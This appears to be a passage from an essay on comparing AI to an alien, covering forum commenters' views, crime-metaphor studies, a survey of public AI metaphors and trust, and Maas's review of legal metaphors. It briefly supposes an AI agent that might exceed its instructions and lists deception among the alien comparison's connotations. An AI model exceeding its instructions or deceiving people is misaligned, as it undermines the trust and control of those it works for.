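Some people do use the alien comparison to raise a question rather than to make a forecast. *The metaphors of artificial intelligence* (Mitchell, 2024) quotes Terrence Sejnowski, a pioneer of neural networks, who wrote that it was as if "a space alien suddenly appeared" and could talk to us in an eerily human way. He then asked what kind of intelligence this was, if it wasn't human.

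Comparing AI to an alien species conveys more than our ignorance, which "AI is like a sealed box" would convey just as well. It also suggests that AI is alive, has purposes, and may be dangerous. Barnett said that the word "alien" made him think of beings who share no history with us, lack our social concepts, and may be bent on extermination, as in Hollywood films. The first two traits don't fit a system that learned from human writing, and the third needs evidence. The same commenter added that wrongly expecting safety could kill everyone, while wrongly expecting disaster would mainly cause delay. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make the comparison more accurate.

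The last reply treats analogies as weak evidence, which people should set aside when they have a model of how something works or an uncontroversial class of similar cases. By this standard, our sentence counts for very little as a forecast, since we have observed no alien species. The commenter still thought that comparing analogies was a good first step towards a real model.

Chris Leong thought most people need something concrete, and suggested pairing each analogy with a plausible alternative. For example, someone could say that an AI agent may generalise in unfamiliar ways, like an alien, but that it learned from our writing and works for a company, like an employee. This is less memorable than a single analogy, but it would make it harder to choose a comparison just for its effect.

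### Beasts and viruses

Barnett admits he can't prove what listeners picture when they hear "alien". Psychologists have tried to measure how metaphors for other subjects, most famously crime, affect people.

In 2011, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read about crime in a city and propose a solution. Those who read that crime was a "beast" preying on the city were more likely to suggest police and prisons, while those who read that it was a "virus" infecting the city were more inclined towards social reform. According to the abstract, reproduced in *Crime and Metaphor* (2020), a single metaphor could change opinions by more than the existing difference between Democrats and Republicans. Participants didn't think the metaphor had influenced them, and usually pointed to the crime figures instead.

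Matthijs Maas points out in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* that most people favoured law and order under either metaphor. The "virus" metaphor made that majority smaller but did not reverse it.

Later results were mixed. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, had people choose from a list of solutions instead of inventing their own, and again reported that the metaphors influenced their answers. Gerard Steen and colleagues ran their own versions in 2014 and found that the metaphors made no difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, found that public opinion about crime had changed since the first studies, but that the metaphors still affected people's reasoning. They stressed that researchers need current information about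 opinion and carefully controlled materials. The results could also depend on how researchers classify the answers, since a neighbourhood watch might count as either policing or community reform.

Small effects are also easy to miss. If a proportion *p*₁ of one group supports a policy and *p*₂ of the other does, a study with the usual statistical standards needs roughly this many people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

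*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

A study would need about 170 people per group to detect the effect of a metaphor that raised support from 50% to 65%, and about 1,560 per group if the metaphor raised support to 55%. A failed replication may therefore mean only that the effect is smaller than the first study suggested.

Together, the crime studies make it plausible that a metaphor can change some people's views without their noticing. They don't show how large the effect would be for AI. It could be larger if people are easier to influence on an unfamiliar subject, or smaller if films have already given them a picture of AI that one more sentence won't change.

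### What the public compares AI to

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like". They recruited 12,933 people, about 1,000 in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted most of the 11,790 usable answers into 20 groups. The most common groups were a tool and a brain, at 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9%.

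"Alien" isn't one of the 20 groups. The closest are a life form that might grow beyond human control and an unexplored realm such as the ocean or outer space, with 2% each, and the people who mentioned an unexplored realm mostly wrote about discovery rather than danger. Most of the public evidently wasn't thinking of the comparison that researchers argue about so much.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how humanlike, warm and competent each answer made AI sound. For human-likeness, they used a language model to compare the probability of a human pronoun with that of "it". "AI is a teacher" counts as humanlike because "He is a teacher" is more natural than "It is a teacher". Over the period, the share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. The pronoun test might well count "AI is an alien" as humanlike too, since "He is an alien" also sounds natural.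 That would fit the earlier worry that comparing AI to an alien brings back human traits the comparison was supposed to remove.

They then checked how well these answers predicted people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it. The table shows, in rounded figures, how much of the variation between people each set of facts explained.

| Information about each person | Trust in AI | Willingness to use AI |
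|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, ethnicity, AI use and date of survey | 12% | 10% |
| Adding which metaphor they chose | 3% more | 2% more |
| Adding how warm, competent and humanlike it was | 6% more | 5% more |
| Total | 21% | 18% |

The warmth and competence a metaphor conveyed were among the strongest predictors of trust, while the choice of metaphor itself added little. People who called AI a thief tended to distrust it, although a thief is human. Women's metaphors were on average more humanlike than men's but less warm, and women trusted AI less. So making AI sound human doesn't necessarily make people trust it.

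These results can't show that metaphors cause trust. People may call a chatbot a friend because they already trust it. Participants also gave their metaphor before answering the questions about trust, so thinking of one could have affected their answers. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge both problems but still recommend calling AI a "tool" rather than a "genie" or "god", to discourage people from trusting it too much. That seems sensible for a chatbot that makes things up, though "tool" would be a poor warning about an agent that might exceed its instructions.

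### Nobody seems to have tested "alien"

Researchers have tested some metaphors for AI. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it matters whether designers present a chatbot through a human or a non-human metaphor, and that people tend to prefer AI when the metaphor suggests less competence. Other experiments change the system itself, or the account of how people use it, rather than the metaphor. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that a humanlike design made people see the AI as more human, but that the effects on trust and engagement varied around the world.

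The experiment measured trust with a game as well as with questions. Each participant had 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number of them to the AI. The experimenters tripled the points sent, and the AI decided how many to return. Someone who sent 40 points and got 60 back would finish with 120, but would have only 60 if the AI returned nothing. The researchers told participants that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points, which gave them a more definite reason for caution than any comparison with an alien would. A similar game could show whether a metaphor changes what people do as well as what they say.

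*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) compared people's responses to descriptions of officials working alone and officials using AI. People felt less in control when the officials used AI. The paper suggests this may be because AI's impersonal nature seems "alien", though the descriptions people read did not call it that. The findings on trust are hard to interpret, because the paper reports that describing AI's benefits raised trust in government but also that every description involving AI lowered trust in institutions.

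No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of calling AI an alien, so claims that the word frightens people or keeps them open-minded are guesses. A test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give four groups the same facts about an AI agent and compare it to an alien for one group, a tool for another and a new employee for a third, with no comparison for the fourth. They could then ask what people think the agent wants, how much access they would give it, and which laws they support. The "alien" group should be less certain about the agent's motives if the commenter who defended the alien comparison is right, and more confident that it is hostile if Barnett is right.

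### Metaphors in law and policy

Courts and governments may be more sensitive to comparisons than survey participants are, because lawyers often decide new cases by likening them to old ones. Maas collected 55 descriptions of AI and noted what each draws policymakers' attention to. These are a few of them:

| AI as | Draws attention to |
|---|---|
| A product | Purchasing rules and product safety |
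| An animal | Liability for harm, and protection from abuse |
| A strategic asset, like nuclear weapons | Rivalry between states, and the spread of the technology |
| A market or bureaucracy | Bias, and whether it serves the people it acts for |
| An alien or shoggoth | Inhumanity, incomprehensibility and deception |

The first three comparisons lead fairly directly to existing laws and treaties, but the alien comparison doesn't, because no court has had to decide who is responsible for an alien. A lawmaker who takes it seriously may conclude that AI needs entirely new rules, or that ordinary rules can't help, without checking whether product law already covers part of the problem.

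Maas thinks a metaphor can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, but one of his own examples suggests otherwise. In lawsuits over AI image generators, artists described the systems as collage tools that store compressed copies of their pictures. Others replied that the systems don't store such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement. The collage comparison therefore includes a factual claim that people can check, and if that claim is false, the comparison is wrong in the respect that matters most to a copyright case.

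Barnett's preference for literal argument is a good one, but avoiding metaphors wouldn't remove the problem, because literal definitions also affect what people notice. Maas cites research by Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by humanlike performance. Krafft and colleagues suggest that defining AI by humanlike performance may direct policymakers' attention towards future threats.

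A National Education Policy Center commentary on Mitchell's essay raises a different concern, that people who call a chatbot's output "writing" or "counselling" may come to expect less of human writers and counsellors. According to the commentary, Mitchell wants metaphors that accurately present AI as a computational simulation of particular tasks. This correction is useful for someone who confides in a chatbot, but an AI that simulates a hacker can still break into a real computer.

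Maas recommends asking what other comparison someone could have used and what the chosen one leaves out. One important thing "alien" leaves out is the company that builds the AI, which a court can order to pay for harm the AI does.
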